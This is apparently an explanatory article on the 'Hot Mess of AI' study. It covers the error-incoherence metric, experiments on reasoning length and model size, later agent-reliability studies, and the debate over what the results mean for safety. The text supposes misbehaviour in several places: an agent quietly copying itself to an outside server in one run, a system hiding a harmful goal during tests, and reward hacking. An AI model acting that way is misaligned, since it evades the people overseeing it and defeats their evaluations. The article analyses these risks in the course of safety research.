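Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced these opinions with a measurement. The team, which included Sohl-Dickstein, gave a model the same question many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = (sum of variance over all questions) / (sum of error over all questions)

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how far its answers fall from that average. A score of 0 means the model makes the same mistakes every time, and a score near 1 means almost all of its error comes from variation between attempts.

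An answer to a four-option question can be written as four numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. The error is then the squared distance from the correct answer. (The main results use another measure of distance, but this one gave similar patterns.)

| How the model answers | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the same wrong option | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
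| Picks each of the three wrong options equally often | 2.00 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Picks all four options equally often | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Right 99% of the time, otherwise picks a wrong option at random | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 0.0199 | 0.99 |

The first two models are equally wrong, but only the second varies its answers. The last model is almost perfect and has by far the highest score, because its rare mistakes differ from its usual answers. A model's score can also rise because the model improves. If a model that always picks the same wrong option learns to answer correctly half the time, its score rises from 0 to 0.5. At 90% correct, its score is 0.9.

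On a single pass/fail test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate. For example, if a model's code passes a test in 70% of runs, the error is 0.3 and the variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so the error-incoherence is 0.21 / 0.3 = 0.7. Over many equally weighted tests, it is the chance that a new run would pass a test that another run failed. It does not measure whether the failures serve a goal.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

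Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, all from 2025. They also trained their own small models.

| Task | Design |
|---|---|
| GPQA and MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 30 answers per question, using ten different sets of example questions in the prompt |
| SWE-bench (500 real software problems) | 30 runs per problem, scored by which tests the code passes |
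| Safety questions, for example about being disconnected | 30 answers per question, in multiple-choice and open-ended versions |
| Synthetic optimizer | Small transformers imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function |

The clearest result is that errors varied more when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. On GPQA, this increase was nearly identical for Qwen3 models of every size, although the larger ones were more accurate. In an example chosen for its high variance, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected.

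Models reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain this pattern. To check, the researchers split the attempts at each question by median length. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence than the shorter ones but about the same accuracy. The same held for SWE-bench runs with more actions.

This comparison removes differences in difficulty between questions, but longer reasoning may still result from uncertainty rather than cause random errors. A model that recalls an answer can stop early, while one that is unsure may try several approaches and reach a different answer each time. For some questions, short arguments may also support only one answer, while long arguments can support several.

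The experiments with reasoning budgets fit the view that length is mainly a symptom. With larger budgets, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If length itself made answers more random, larger budgets should have increased error-incoherence. Hägele and colleagues suspect that larger budgets give a model more chances to correct its mistakes, though they could not confirm this. Longer reasoning also did not reliably reduce cognitive biases in Kraishan's tests or make probabilities more coherent in Potash's.

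Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on the easiest MMLU questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, though the trend was noisy. Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but for Llama 3 models error-incoherence did not rise even on the hardest questions. In the question groups where it did rise, bias fell faster than variance as models got larger. This would happen if a model went from always failing a hard question to sometimes getting it right, so the rise need not mean that larger models are more erratic.

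In the synthetic task, the models ranged from about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, and bias again fell much faster than variance as size increased. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably. But they ran these models at temperature zero, so a model would follow the same path every time from a given starting point. The variance here is between starting points, not between repeated answers to one question.

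Averaging several answers reduced error-incoherence as theory predicts. When o4-mini answered each GPQA question 320 times, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, and bias stayed the same. If bias² is 0.4 and variance is 0.6, averaging four answers cuts variance to 0.15 and error-incoherence from 0.60 to 0.27. Averaging works for exam questions, but not for actions an agent can't undo, such as deleting a file or sending an email.

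### Later tests

Several studies since then have measured how much models' failures vary, though none repeats the original experiments on the leading models of late 2026. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that wrong answers to mathematics problems matched each other more often in reasoning models than in models without reasoning, in all eight cases. A majority vote would not catch such errors, because the attempts agree on the wrong answer. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because reasoning may remove careless slips and leave the mistakes a model makes consistently, even if its longest attempts vary more than its shorter ones.

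A model's accuracy and consistency can also change separately. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), 38 models answered 60 tasks from a graduate economics exam, with and without misleading information. The type of reasoning a model used had no detectable effect on how much accuracy it lost when the misleading information was included, but it did affect how often the model repeated the same answer.

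An agent's score on a task with many steps can vary a great deal between runs. On one expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 on its first run and 0.10 on its third. A Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70, while a Doubao model scored 0.10 every time. A single run that scored 0.10 could not have distinguished the model that reliably fails from the two that sometimes nearly succeed.

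Some variation is harmless. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) examined 1,140 runs by six models and found that agents usually chose the same tools in the same order but filled in the details differently. Consistency in the choice and order of tools predicted success, but consistency in the details did not.

Developers can also reduce harmful variation without averaging. In *FIRE*, Agarwal and Jain (2026) added instructions and blocked certain actions at points where agents had previously gone wrong. The share of 87 computer tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol completed on both of two attempts rose from 64.4% to 73.6%, while the share it completed at least once changed by only 1.2 percentage points. Both work for a company called Failproof AI, but they also ran a randomised comparison. Agents succeeded in 61% of eligible tasks with the real instructions, 39% with none and 36% with sham instructions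 given at the same moments.

More capable agents are not always more consistent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found only small improvements in overall reliability over 24 months of model development. Calibration, robustness and safety generally improved with model size, but consistency often got worse. This fits the mixed results on size in *The Hot Mess of AI*, although the two projects measured consistency differently. Agents with similar success rates can also differ widely in consistency. In *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026), GPT-4o solved 25% of tasks and scored 0.81 for consistency, while an agent built on Llama 405B solved 26% and scored 0.07.

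### Long tasks

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) tested two models on tasks of increasing length. The figures below are success rates in one of its four areas, with the standard deviation across three runs.

| Task length | GPT-5-mini | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 93% ± 6 | 96% ± 6 |
| Second | 41% ± 17 | 26% ± 6 |
| Third | 26% ± 23 | 11% ± 11 |
| Longest | 7% ± 6 | 4% ± 6 |

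The runs differed most at intermediate task lengths. On the longest tasks the models almost always failed, so the runs could not differ much. When a whole task counts as one pass or fail, error-incoherence cannot exceed the average success rate. For GPT-5-mini on the longest tasks, it would therefore be at most about 0.07, and nearly all of the model's failures would count as systematic.

Those failures could still be pure accidents. Suppose each step has an independent 1% chance of ruining a task. The agent succeeds on 61% of 50-step tasks, 37% of 100-step tasks and 0.7% of 500-step tasks. Its error-incoherence falls from 0.61 to 0.007 as tasks lengthen, even though chance causes every failure. The finding that errors become more random on longer tasks thus depends partly on how researchers score the outcome. For SWE-bench, Hägele and colleagues scored each test separately instead of requiring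 the code to pass them all, which allows more variation to show. Unlike the slips in this example, real slips are not independent, because a confused agent tends to stay confused, as *Beyond pass@1* (2026) points out.

Agents can now sustain much longer work than the models in these experiments. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks the task length, measured in human expert time, at which METR predicts an agent will succeed 50% or 80% of the time. A longer time horizon means fewer failures at a given length, but it does not show whether the remaining failures are systematic or random. An agent with a 50% success rate would have an error-incoherence of 0 if it always completed half of the tasks and never the other half, but 0.5 if it completed each task on half of its attempts.

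### The dispute over what follows

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the LessWrong user RobertM objected that the word "incoherence" would mislead readers. The original text used it without the prefix "error-", and in ordinary English an incoherent agent is one that can't pursue a goal. One of the paper's authors agreed that the term had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. This author also listed properties the team had not studied, including how many errors a model makes and whether the errors within a single attempt are consistent with one another.

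That last property matters a great deal for safety. An agent might do its job properly in 99 runs out of 100, but spend hours in the other run skilfully copying itself to an outside server. Its incoherence score would be about 0.99 because its errors vary almost entirely between runs, even though it pursues a goal consistently throughout the run that goes wrong.

RobertM also argued that the results on model size were mixed at best and leaned towards larger models being more coherent. Sohl-Dickstein replied that error-incoherence clearly increased with intelligence in two of the three settings. But those two were the survey and the synthetic optimizer. In the third, the only one with real language models, the result depended on the difficulty of the question. The revised blog post by Hägele and colleagues fairly describes the relationship as inconsistent.

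Another criticism is that the measure combines failures with different causes. An agent may forget an instruction it read thousands of tokens earlier, or fail to look up a fact that would have warned it of danger. It may also understand the situation but resolve a conflict between two aims badly. All three failures can vary between runs, but they need different remedies. Repeating the instruction just before a risky step would help only with the first. Hägele and colleagues agree that describing complex incoherent behaviour in more natural settings remains an important problem.

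The sharpest disagreement is about superintelligence. RobertM imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, and asked why its high error-incoherence should reassure anyone. Sohl-Dickstein answered that such a model would be much safer than one with mostly consistent errors, because any unintended goal it pursued would differ between copies and over time. He called parts of the original blog post sloppy and apologised for it, but defended extrapolating from the measurements. Loss trends in small models have often held for very capable ones, and he expects measured trends in error to predict superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do.

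The comparison with loss is weak for model size, because loss falls steadily as models grow, while error-incoherence rises or falls depending on the questions. It is stronger for reasoning length, where the trend at least had the same direction across the original experiments. But extrapolating that trend assumes that future failures will resemble wrong exam answers and broken code. A system that hid a harmful goal during tests would make few errors to measure. Sohl-Dickstein replied that such a system fits the framework because its failures would be consistent. That is true once the system acts on the goal, but earlier measurements would miss the goal.

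The experiments also used tasks where the target was correct. If developers reward the wrong thing, training pushes a model towards a consistent error, and Hägele and colleagues expect that error to dominate as models become more capable. Their results are therefore no reason to worry less about goals that training instils by mistake. They agree, and recommend more work on badly chosen training goals and on reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in ways its developers did not intend.

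For most uses, total error matters more than the mix of consistent and random error. Suppose one system fails in 10% of tasks with an error-incoherence of 0.2, and another fails in 1% with a score of 0.9. Consistent error then accounts for 8 percentage points of the first system's failure rate and 0.1 of the second's. The second system has less total error and less consistent error, although its failures look more random.

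The mix of random and consistent failures matters more when total error is similar. Where the work allows retries or votes, they can remove random failures but not consistent ones. Consistent failures can also affect many copies at once. If 1,000 agents each have an independent 1% chance of failing at a task, about ten will fail and the others can carry on. But if they all share a flaw that appears only in a rare situation, all 1,000 can fail when it arises. Random failures are still dangerous when a single one does irreversible damage. An agent that takes an irreversible action a million times, with a one in 100,000 chance of disaster each time, will cause about ten disasters.
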